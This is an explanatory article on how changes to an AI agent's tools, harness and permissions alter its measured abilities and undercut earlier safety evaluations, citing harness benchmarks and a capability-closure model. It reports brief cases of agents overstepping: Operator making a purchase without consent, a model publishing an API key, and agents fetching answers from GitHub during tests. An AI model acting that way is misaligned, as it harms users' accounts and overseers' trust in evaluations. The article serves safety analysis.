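# How changes to an AI agent's tools and interfaces affect its abilities and its safety evaluations

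## What makes up an AI agent, and what counts as changing its tools?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a machine-learning model, now usually a large language model, works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing its result until the task ends. A language model takes in and produces text, and it needs other software to turn that text into actions, such as opening a file, sending an email or moving a robot arm. What an agent can accomplish and what damage it can do therefore depend on this software as well as on the model, and developers can change the software without retraining the model.

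Developers and regulators use safety tests to decide whether an agent is fit for release, and every such test examines a model with a particular set of tools. If the developer later adds a tool, widens the agent's access or moves the model into different software, the old result describes an earlier version of the system. The difference is sometimes trivial, but to judge whether it is, one must first know what parts make up an agent.

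### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, a company runs an assistant for its office staff. The assistant can read the private files on a shared drive and write drafts of letters and announcements into a folder, where an employee reviews them. It has no other way to affect anything. A manager types a request for a short announcement of the new opening hours.

The software around the model first assembles a long piece of text, the context. It contains the company's standing instructions, the manager's request, and a description of each tool, with its name, a sentence or two on what it does, and the arguments it takes, such as a file path. From this the model produces a short structured request to call the file-reading tool on a memo about opening hours. The request is only text, and the file isn't opened until the surrounding software checks the request and runs the function. The software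 then adds the memo's contents to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. On the second pass the model may call the drafting tool, and on the third it may write a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls one such pass a turn in its developer documentation. Its example is a request to fix failing software tests. In the first turn, the model runs the tests from the command line and gets back three failures. In the second, it opens the source file and the test file. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) credit ReAct, a 2023 method, with giving this cycle its standard form by interleaving the model's reasoning with its actions.

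The model therefore interacts with its tools only through text. Its only information about the file system is the description it received and the results returned, so changing the description can change the model's behaviour even when the function behind it stays the same. The model's output has an effect only when the software acts on it.

### Model, harness and environment

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw the narrowest boundary around the model. They treat a language model as a mathematical function that maps a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) to a score for every token in its vocabulary. They count even the procedure that picks the next token from those scores as a background condition of a test rather than part of the model. They regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention and, as a rule of thumb, say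 that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. When the surrounding software grows complicated enough, they would treat the model and software together as a new model.

Most engineers now call that software the harness. It runs the loop, manages the context and executes the tool calls. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" to a series of articles from the software company LangChain in early 2026. The documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it, an example that *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) repeats. Many papers still use the older word "scaffold". Some writers use it only for what developers put together before a run, such as the standing instructions and tool definitions,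 and use "harness" for the software that executes the run. Gertler and colleagues drop the distinction because, in practice, the harness rebuilds this material while the agent is working.

There is less agreement about where the harness ends. Gertler and colleagues exclude the model's weights and the environment the agent acts on, such as the code it is editing. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes the file system, the browsers, the choice of model and the model's sampling settings. Developers also train some models further with a particular harness, which makes the model and harness harder to separate. Two teams that say they tested "the same harness" may therefore have held different things constant. It is safer to name a configuration, meaning one exact combination of model version, harness, tools, permissions, safeguards and environment.

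A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a shell (a command line for running programs), a browser, an email account, or a robot arm. Many tools now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. An interface is the form in which the agent sees its surroundings and issues its actions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, splits the interface into an observation side and an action side. The office assistant might see the shared drive's contents as a text list and open a file by naming it, or it might see the same drive in a screenshot and open the same file by clicking at certain coordinates.

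Permissions are a further matter. Gertler and colleagues list eight components of a harness, and they insist on keeping permissions apart from sandboxing, the technical walls around the files, networks and processes that an agent's code can reach. Permissions settle which actions inside those walls the agent may take without asking. Either can fail while the other holds. An agent in a perfectly sealed workspace can still delete the work in it without authorization, and an approval rule cannot contain a program that has already got out. (They built the list mainly on coding agents, and they present its use elsewhere as a hypothesis.)

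Instructions also differ from permissions. An instruction such as "ask before you publish" is only text in the model's context, and the harness doesn't enforce it unless someone has written a check into the harness. Even training the model to ask may not be enough. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recounts a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained the agent to seek consent before irreversible steps such as purchases.

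### Affordance, capability and propensity

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues define "affordances" as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that an AI system's surroundings offer it. Their usual example is internet access. Stix and colleagues adopt this definition and treat permissions as a separate concept. For example, a system may be technically able to reach and read a social media site but lack permission to publish there, or it may have permission to publish but no connection to the site. Both groups worked at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, so their shared definition is not evidence that the term is widely used this way.

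Harding and Sharadin give the most careful account of "capability". Roughly, a model has the capability to do something when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that models have intentions. This definition means little until someone specifies the circumstances, which Harding and Sharadin say include the documentation for any plug-ins the model can call and any external system that executes its output.

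As the company first set it up, the office assistant seems unable to publish an announcement on the company's website, because none of its tools lead to the web. Yet if the same model were given a posting tool, it would very probably write a correct call to it at the first attempt. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, publishing is among the assistant's absolute capabilities, the things it could do given some hypothetical set of affordances, but not among its contextual capabilities, the things it could do right now with the affordances it has. They also define reachable capabilities, which include contextual capabilities and whatever the system could do with affordances it might go on to obtain. In their example, GPT-4 fails to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a web browser it could find a calculator page. The claim that the assistant can publish therefore has no definite truth value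 until the speaker specifies its tools and permissions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) accordingly includes auxiliary tools in its description of the system under test, along with the system's version, settings and computing budget.

Adding a tool usually changes both what an agent can reach and, a little or a lot, what it knows how to do. This is a weakness in the scheme, because Sharkey and colleagues hold that new affordances leave absolute capabilities unchanged. They also observe that text in the context can teach a model something new, so a system prompt containing the manual for hacking software may give a system offensive skills that the bare model lacked. A tool normally comes with text of this kind, in its description and instructions for use. Adding one may therefore change the agent's capability profile, meaning its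 pattern of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task.

Propensity is how often a system behaves in a certain way when it is able to. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually refused requests for harmful content but could produce some when users tricked it past its refusals. Tools matter to this definition because they can determine whether a system is able to behave in a given way. An assistant without web access can't leak anything to the web, so even a thousand trials without a leak wouldn't show how it would behave with access.

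*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) uses "capabilities" and "affordances" differently. It sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability framework for organizations that have to manage many agents. It defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has, such as running code or making payments. Affordances are the system's components and design, including its tools and access controls. If the office assistant is given a posting tool, Khoo and colleagues would say it has gained a capability, whereas Sharkey and colleagues would say it has gained an affordance that lets it use an ability it already had. Khoo and colleagues focus on actions because several search services permit the same action, while a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub permits many, so rules written for each tool would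 soon be out of date. That is sensible for a company drawing up controls, but the conditional sense is better for judging whether a test result still holds after a change of tools, because it separates the model's contribution from that of its surroundings.

### What the tests are for

A capability evaluation is meant to find out what a system can do when someone makes a serious effort to draw out its abilities. That effort, made through prompts, tools, harness and computing budget, is called elicitation. Developers and regulators use the results to judge whether a system is safe to release, and prospective users to judge whether it can take over a job. Sharkey and colleagues warn that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but cannot conclusively show that it is absent.

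A propensity evaluation, which Sharkey and colleagues call an alignment evaluation, estimates how often a system does something it is capable of doing, in conditions like those of real use. They expect it to be harder than a capability evaluation, because one success in any setting establishes a capability, while estimating a tendency requires a representative sample from an enormous range of possible settings.

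A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It is meant to show a decision-maker why the test results and safeguards together justify using the system there.

### Kinds of change

The table sorts changes to an agent's tools and interfaces by what they alter, using the office assistant as the example. "Action set", a term from research on learning systems, means all the actions available to a system at a given moment.

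| Change | In the office assistant | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Tool added or removed | A posting tool joins the file tools | The action set |
| Description or argument format altered | The file reader takes a document number instead of a path | The text from which the model works out how to call the tool |
| Different interface to the same function | Screenshots and clicks replace text commands | The form of what the model sees and of what it must produce |
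| Wider permissions or network access | Overwriting files no longer needs approval | The reach of tools the agent already has |
| New harness | Another vendor's software runs the same model | Memory, planning, retries and stopping rules, often all at once |
| New physical actuator | The assistant controls a sorting arm in the mail room | Effects in the physical world |

The rows overlap. A robot arm appears to a language model as one more tool description, and a new harness often brings its own tools and permissions. A change in permissions or network access is the easiest to overlook, because the list of tools can stay identical while a shell gains internet access.

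Gertler and colleagues call a change material if it alters any of the eight components of the harness, the model paired with it, or the ability to record and reverse changes. A new argument format for the file reader would qualify. But this standard is for deciding which changes to log, and most of them might be harmless. Sharkey and colleagues go further and ask for an audit of every proposed change to a system's affordances, including new actuators, interfaces and plug-ins, and changed guardrails. Neither standard alone measures how much of the earlier evidence a given change invalidates.

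Suppose the company gives its assistant the posting tool, which takes a title and a body of text and puts them on a public website. The model version, harness, file access and standing instructions stay the same. Before the change, the company had tested the assistant and found that its drafts were accurate but occasionally included a confidential figure, which the reviewing employee struck out. That employee was part of the tested configuration. If the harness requires approval for every post, a person can still catch such a figure before it is published. If the harness allows automatic posting, nobody checks the draft first, and the same agent can both read private files and publish text, a combination with dangers of its own. The earlier tests measured how often a confidential figure got into a draft, but the assistant had no way to publish one in those tests.

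## How much do tools and interfaces change what an agent can do?

The posting tool gave the office assistant its first route to the web. With most tool changes, the agent can already attempt the job, and its developer hopes that a better editor or a new harness will help it succeed more often or at lower cost. Researchers measure the effect by changing the software around a fixed model and counting the tasks the agent completes. Most use programming tasks, which a computer can grade by running tests on the agent's code. Some have found that a new harness nearly doubles a model's score, while others have found no measurable change.

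### An editor built for a language model

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues argued in *SWE-agent* (2024) that language models need software designed around their own strengths and weaknesses, much as human programmers do. At the time, programming agents typically worked through existing programs such as the Linux shell. The shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it often prints nothing after an edit, even a bad one. Human programmers get around this by using editors that highlight mistakes.

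SWE-agent's file viewer shows at most 100 lines of a file, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. To edit the file, the model gives a start line, an end line and the new text, and the viewer then shows the result. A linter (a program that checks code for errors) checks each edit before it takes effect. If the edit would introduce a serious mistake, such as broken indentation, the software discards it, returns the error and prompts the model to try again. The search commands list up to 50 matches in a compact summary and prompt the model to narrow its query when there are more. SWE-agent also keeps the context short by reducing all but the last five command outputs to one line each.

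Yang and colleagues tested SWE-agent on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problem reports from real Python projects, in which an agent succeeds if its patch passes the project's tests. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of them. The best earlier system, which looked up relevant files and wrote a patch without any interaction, had solved 3.8%. Part of that gap comes from the interface and part from letting the model act at all. SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, allows a fairer comparison. On it, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% through a plain shell and 18.0% through SWE-agent. The paper's main reported gain, 10.7 points, is larger because it compares SWE-agent, which had seen a worked example, with a shell agent that had not. When neither agent sees the example, the gap is 9 points.

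They then removed or altered one part at a time. Without the editor, the score fell from 18.0% to 10.3%, slightly below the plain shell's score. Without the linter, it was 15.0%. Once an edit had failed, the chance that the model would eventually get it right dropped from 90.5% to 57.2%, so catching an error early helped a lot. Showing either less or more of the file in the viewer also lowered the score, to 14.3% with a 30-line window and 12.7% with the whole file.

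Surprisingly, adding one search tool made the agent worse. The agent solved 15.7% of tasks with no search tool, but only 12.0% with a tool that showed matches one at a time, modelled on search in human editors. When there were many matches, the model tended to step through every one until it ran out of money or context. Some of the smaller effects are uncertain, because 3 points on this benchmark is only nine tasks, and Yang and colleagues saw individual tasks change outcome between repeated runs.

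Newer models seem to need this kind of help much less. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 inside Claude Code on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Removing either the file-editing tools or the shell left its score within one task of the normal runs. They also tested mini-SWE-agent, a harness from the SWE-agent project that gives the model only a shell. With Claude Opus 5.5, mini-SWE-agent solved 37 of the 45 tasks, and Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs.

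*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar comparison within a single harness. The full tool set includes file tools that require the model to read a file before writing to it and that run automatic checks after each edit. The reduced set has little more than the shell. According to Liu and Han's summary, capable models did as well with the shell, and at lower cost. The editor that added almost 8 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score may therefore do little for a model that rarely makes editing mistakes, although 45 tasks are too few to rule out a difference of several points.

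### Large differences

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce published scientific results. The agent gets a paper's code and must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The benchmark's team had built a standard harness, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms. In December 2025 the team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the researcher Nicholas Carlini had obtained very different results by running Anthropic's models in Claude Code.

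| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Among the older models, Sonnet 4 gained six tasks and Opus 4.1 lost four, out of a total of 45 inferred from the scores. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a single run for nearly every entry, so either change could be largely luck. Luck can't plausibly explain Opus 4.5's gain of sixteen tasks. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code and also cost less to run there. The leaderboard lists $87 for the whole benchmark, against $153 or $169 in CORE-Agent, depending on the reasoning setting.

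After the switch, the team checked the remaining failures by hand. The automatic grader had rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences, and some questions allowed more than one reasonable reading. The team marked eight tasks as correct and dropped a ninth, which nobody could reproduce any longer because a dataset had gone offline. These grading changes raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. The team published no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so the harness comparison remains 42% with CORE-Agent against 78% with Claude Code.

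Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, made a wider comparison of five models in three harnesses. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The study used 139 questions, with three attempts at each, and Starace registered the hypotheses and design before collecting data. The baseline harness was a simple ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and the third had the model write a full plan before carrying it out.

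The largest gap was 28 points, on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with the simple loop. Starace analyzed the data in three ways, and only one produced this figure. Some requests failed because Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the client software could not read, mainly with the two more structured harnesses. Excluding the affected attempts gives the 28-point gap, while counting them as wrong answers reduces it to 14. Excluding them could inflate the structured harnesses' scores if the failures tended to occur on difficult questions. When Starace kept only the questions that every combination of model and harness had completed at least once, the results stayed close to the lower figures.

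The tools also differed, although Starace had planned to give all three harnesses the same set. The baseline kept its original shell, Python and a browser that the model had to steer from page to page, while the other two harnesses had a shell, Python, a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with the baseline therefore measures the combined effect of the loop's structure and the tools. For Opus 4.7, the two structured harnesses had almost the same advantage over the baseline in the regression, so most of the 28 points comes from this combined effect, and better tools might account for much of it. The Claude Haiku 4.5 results are better evidence that structure matters, because they compare two harnesses with identical tools. On the easier questions, Haiku scored only 22.6% when it had to plan everything in advance, clearly less than with the planner, actor and rater.

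On the harder questions, excluding faulty attempts, Opus 4.7 depended on its harness more than any other Anthropic model tested, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend on it less. GPT-5.5's scores, by contrast, varied across harnesses by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. All five models ran with their reasoning modes off, contrary to the original plan, so the figures are harder to apply to normal use.

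### Small differences

METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, reports each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Critics had suspected that METR's general-purpose harnesses held models back, since AI companies put so much work into Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR therefore measured Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a METR harness that generates several possible actions at each step and executes the one it rates highest.

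Neither company's harness did significantly better. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors METR's own harness but isn't conclusive. In case Claude Code needed more tokens, METR also raised its limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary estimate barely changed.

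This result has some limitations. METR described its adaptations of the two products as rough and said that a few changes to the prompts might have helped moderately. It tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version tuned for programming, though it doubted that the tuned version would more than double the time horizon. Both products are also designed for a human user who checks in occasionally, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present. The result applies to long unattended tasks, and a test of this size could have missed a smaller advantage.

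*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose solved 48% and both OpenCode and OpenHands solved 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose solved 38% and the other two 46%. Even this 8-point gap is borderline, since its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 18 points. The harnesses failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when stuck, while OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns. A user would therefore have to check OpenHands's work more carefully than Goose's, even though OpenHands scored no worse.

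Token use differed far more. With Qwen, OpenCode used about 1.1 million tokens for each task it solved, roughly 40 times Goose's 28,000. Part of this gap may come from how the tokens were counted. Goose's figure works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is remarkably low because an agent loop normally resends its instructions and history every turn. Vats and Golev also describe Goose as loading a listing of the project's files at the start, which would add to its count. They consider the ratio sound because both figures are totals, but they also list accounting differences among its likely causes.

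A harness also changes over time, often without the user noticing. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's programming agent, running each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the same Qwen model. The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks. Scores did not rise significantly over successive releases (the rank correlation between release order and score was 0.208, with p = 0.231), and one of the earliest versions scored highest, at 39%. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The newer releases sent longer instructions and took 18% more turns.

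Much of the 16-point range could be due to chance. Two identical runs disagreed on 12.3% of the tasks. By a rough calculation, that much disagreement would spread the scores of 35 identical releases over about 10 points on a test of this size. The updates did change how often the agent produced any patch, from 52% to 94% of cases depending on the release, but they had much less effect on the number of correct patches. Ben Sghaier and colleagues left out one release in which a bug had severely restricted the tools, so their results describe working harnesses.

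Liu and Han accounted for chance more directly by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, they could show that eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. No harness was consistently the best.

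They did find exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses'. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, it was 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's. A developer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have misjudged how well it works with the other.

### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but Claude Code gave it no measurable advantage in METR's tests. The benefit of Claude Code therefore varies even for a single model. METR used different tasks and a different baseline, a plain loop that seems to have suited Opus 4.5 well. The CORE-Bench team suspected that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, had begun to hinder stronger ones. If so, the 36-point gain reflects CORE-Agent's weaknesses more than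 Claude Code's strengths. Liu and Han cite an extreme case from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

How much a better interface helps also depends on whether the interface is what stops the agent. Yang and colleagues had a model sort SWE-agent's failures and found that about half were inadequate fixes, while 23.4% involved a string of failed edits. A better editor could help with the failed edits, but it would hardly help a model that had misunderstood the bug. OpenCode's poor result with Qwen3.8-27B seems to come from how it handled the model's limit on the length of a single response. When Qwen hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode did not. As a result, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended there, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised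 the limit on the affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but is not statistically significant.

By contrast, mini-SWE-agent cannot shorten a long history, and 11 of its 45 attempts with the same model overflowed the context. The overflows had little effect on its results, because the other harnesses also failed most of those tasks.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing harnesses, found that weaker models run into such obstacles more often. That fits the declining value of SWE-agent's editor, but Starace's results for Opus 4.7 point the other way. A stronger model may need less protection from its own mistakes and still benefit from a good search tool, so how much a harness matters probably depends on which part of the task it makes easier.

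An agent's performance also depends on how well the model fits the harness, since developers train some models with a particular one. Liu and Han report that Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) found that these models lost up to 29 points when moved to a different harness, while models without such training varied far less. The CORE-Bench team similarly suggested that Opus 4.5 gained from Claude Code because Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well there, but Sonnet 4, which predates that series, gained too. *Harness-Bench* cites a finding from *AgencyBench* (Li and colleagues, 2026) that proprietary models perform best in their own makers' software. Newer evidence suggests that this advantage can be small. Liu and Han estimate Claude Code's lead with Claude Opus 5.5 at about 2 points on the larger set, with a plausible range of 0 to 4.

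An agent's budget can determine whether an inefficient harness only costs more or also solves fewer tasks. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. With a generous budget, this affects only the bill. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With a tight budget, a wasteful harness runs out before it finishes. Liu and Han report that Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, nearly doubled a small model's score by managing context better when the model had room for only 20,000 tokens. The harness that sends the shortest instructions doesn't always use the fewest tokens overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and because each step resends a growing history, mini-SWE-agent used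 the most tokens.

Finally, some published differences are measurement errors. Liu and Han tested three harnesses twice with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On the larger set, the harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference when that run is considered alone. Graders can also favour one harness by accident. METR had to rescore some runs because its scoring code had rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks. In Liu and Han's early trials with web access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub. Scores from those runs would have measured access to the answer rather than skill at repairing code, so Liu and Han discarded them and cut the network connection.

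The controlled comparisons suggest that swapping one competent programming harness for another usually moves a strong model's score by a few points, and that a larger change is a reason to look for something specific that broke or was fixed. Starace also cites Gringras (2026), who found only small effects on safety scores when the question format stayed constant. But all of these harnesses let the model read and change files, and nearly all let it run commands, so they differ far more in convenience than in what they allow the model to do. These results don't imply that an agent would be as little affected by a tool that let it do something entirely new, as the posting tool does for the office assistant.

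### Long lists of tools

Each new tool also gives the model more text to read and more options to choose among. Tool descriptions alone can take up more than 50,000 tokens before the agent sees a request, according to Anthropic guidance cited in *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026). The paper predicts that long lists of tools will make models choose badly. Its own figures come from document search, where accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points as the number of documents given to the model rose from 10 to 100, and it extends them to tools by analogy.

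Direct tests suggest that similarity between tools matters more than their number. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a model selected the correct tool 94.5% of the time when it was the only one available, 93.5% when four randomly chosen tools were added, and 69.75% when the four added tools were similar in meaning. Even when the model picked the right tool, the similar alternatives made it worse at filling in the arguments. *ToolMATH* (2026) reports that similar tools do the most harm in tasks that require many steps, although the number of steps itself has a larger effect.

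A hundred unrelated tools might therefore cause the office assistant less trouble than two with nearly the same description. If one tool saves an announcement for review and the other posts it on the website, choosing the second by mistake publishes an unreviewed draft.

Many systems try to avoid the problem by showing the model only a shortlist of tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) compared a fixed list of five tools with a list whose length varied with the request and was usually shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 87.1% of the time from the fixed list and 93.1% from the variable one. The gap was wider when the right tool was on the list but not at the top (60.9% against 76.8%). A shortlist can also leave out the tool the agent needs. On a collection of 3,251 tools, the fixed list included the right tool somewhat more often overall (64.7% against 61.9%).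 For the hardest requests, however, the fixed list never included it, while the variable list did 16.7% of the time.

Larger models may benefit from a longer list of tools. *InData* (2025), a test of data analysis, gave models either all 100 of its tools or only those used in a verified solution. Smaller models did better with the short list, while large models did better with the full one. A probable reason is that the full list allows other solutions, which a large model can find and use. Removing tools can therefore raise or lower an agent's measured ability.

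### Screens and commands

There is much less controlled evidence comparing screen control with text commands than comparing harnesses. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models lacked the visual understanding to operate graphical programs directly. That judgement is dated, because developers have since trained models specifically on screenshots. *CUA-SWE* (2026) names two such efforts from 2025, UI-TARS and OpenCUA.

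Recent benchmarks tend to combine control through the screen with control through code and commands. In *CUA-SWE*, an agent writes software and operates a computer's screen within the same task. *CUA-SWE* also describes WeaveBench, which mixes graphical programs, command lines and code, and Programming with Pixels, which places the agent in a visual programming environment and tests it both with visual control and with direct access to the file editor and shell. Mixed tasks are closer to real work, but a single score on them can't measure how much worse an agent performs when it has to click. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same model on the same tasks through each interface, more than once.

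Text commands probably make mistakes easier to notice than clicks do. A command names its target, so a mistake usually produces an error message. To click, an agent must find the right spot in an image, and clicking the wrong spot may do something else without warning. Yang and colleagues found that immediate feedback on edits raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by several points, which suggests that unnoticed mistakes hurt performance. But a text command can't show whether a web page's layout looks right, and some programs offer no text commands.

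Screen control also gives an agent access to more programs. With only a command for reading files, the office assistant can do nothing but read files. If it can see and click on an employee's desktop, it can use the email program, the browser and anything else the employee has left open. Comparing scores on tasks that can be done through either interface doesn't measure this difference.

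## Why can one added tool create abilities that none of the tools has alone?

Screen control gives an agent many new actions at once, but adding a single action can also create a danger. Letting the office assistant read private files was acceptable while an employee reviewed every draft it wrote. An assistant that could post but not read files would also be acceptable, because it might publish a clumsy announcement but would have no private information to include. With both tools, the assistant can open a list of salaries in one turn and publish the figures in the next. Both tools work as intended, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem.

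The two tools connect through the model's context, which still holds the file's contents when the model writes the post. Anything one tool returns to an agent can end up in the arguments of the next, whereas in most ordinary software, data passes between functions only where a programmer has written code for it. The company can't simply block this path, because the assistant also needs it to turn a memo about opening hours into an announcement.

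### Capabilities, rules and closure

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) describes the problem mathematically. Each point represents a capability, which may be a tool, an outside service or anything else the system can do. This use of "capability" is closer to Khoo and colleagues' than to Harding and Sharadin's. Each rule states that a system with all the capabilities in one set also has those in another. For the office assistant, one rule is that if it can read private files and post to the web, it can also leak those files. Mathematicians call points joined by such rules a directed hypergraph.

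The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can reach by applying the rules repeatedly until they yield nothing new. Spera's example is a travel agent that starts with two capabilities, interpreting a request and looking up the traveller's profile. Interpreting the request lets it search for flights and hotels and check visa requirements. The two searches and the profile together let it find the best price, and the price and the visa check together let it book a flight. After five rounds, the closure contains all twelve capabilities in the example. The last is a discounted package, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote. An agent can therefore reach a capability that is several steps removed from any it started with.

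The forbidden set contains the capabilities that the system must never reach, and a set of capabilities is safe if its closure includes none of them. Spera's main theorem is that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one.

The proof uses only three capabilities, which for the office assistant are *read*, *post* and *leak*. *Leak* is forbidden, and the only rule is that *read* and *post* together yield *leak*. Because the rule requires both, the closure of {*read*} is {*read*} and the closure of {*post*} is {*post*}, so each set is safe. The closure of {*read*, *post*} is {*read*, *post*, *leak*}, so the combined set is unsafe. One example is enough to prove the theorem, which is only that two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one.

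A combination of tools can create an ability that none of them has alone only if some rule has at least two inputs. If every rule had a single input, one could trace any forbidden capability back along a chain of rules to one starting capability. Whichever of the two original sets contained that starting capability would then have been unsafe on its own. A diagram with arrows from one capability to another therefore can't show this danger unless someone adds an artificial point for "*read* and *post* together".

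Spera acknowledges that logicians already knew this pattern and that security researchers have studied for decades how people combine harmless privileges into harmful ones, but claims credit for applying it to AI agents. The paper is a preprint by a single author at the company Minerva CQ, with a provisional patent on the method, and some of its further results are wrong. One is that capabilities bring diminishing returns, so that a new one never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The three-capability example contradicts this, because *post* adds one capability to an empty set but two to a set that already contains *read*. Another is that it is computationally hard to decide whether a set is a minimal unsafe combination, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe when any member is removed. Spera's own algorithm can decide this quickly by computing the closure of the whole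 set and then of the set without each member in turn. The main theorem doesn't depend on either result.

A developer who had a complete list of rules could recompute the closure after every tool change, in time proportional to the size of the list. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) restates the same definitions in Datalog, a language for querying databases. Computing the closure is therefore easy, and the theorem's practical value depends on whether anyone can write down the rules and whether real agents behave as the rules assume.

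### A published key

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which two routine requests led Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to publish an API key, a secret string that lets anyone who has it use an online account. A developer asked the agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later asked it to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contained the key, and the agent published it along with the code. Neither request would have exposed the key without the other.

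The Brown University researchers also tried a harmless version in which the file contained only a debugging setting. They told the agent what the file contained in both versions, and it still published the key in the version that had one. This was one recorded session, so it doesn't show how often the model would make the same mistake.

Spera's model can't distinguish the two versions, because the agent had the same tools, and therefore the same closure, in both, while the danger depended on what was in the file. A rule that copying and publishing files leads to a leaked secret would also forbid the harmless version, but without that rule the harmful version would be allowed. The agent also ran its publishing commands in a shell, which can copy files too, so that one tool could have done the whole job. Anyone applying the model therefore has to list what each tool can do, not just its name.

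Adam and colleagues replayed the session under several kinds of protection. A sandbox with one fixed policy allowed both the harmless version and the leak. It could have stopped the leak only by cutting off all network access, which would also have blocked the harmless version. Their prototype, which sets a separate policy before each tool call, allowed the harmless version and stopped the leak. It could do this either by cutting network access for that one call or by hiding the configuration file while the rest of the project was sent. But the experiment assumed a source of policies that already had information on which data was sensitive. It therefore supports the enforcement method but doesn't show how a system would recognize a secret.

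### Are the rules known in advance?

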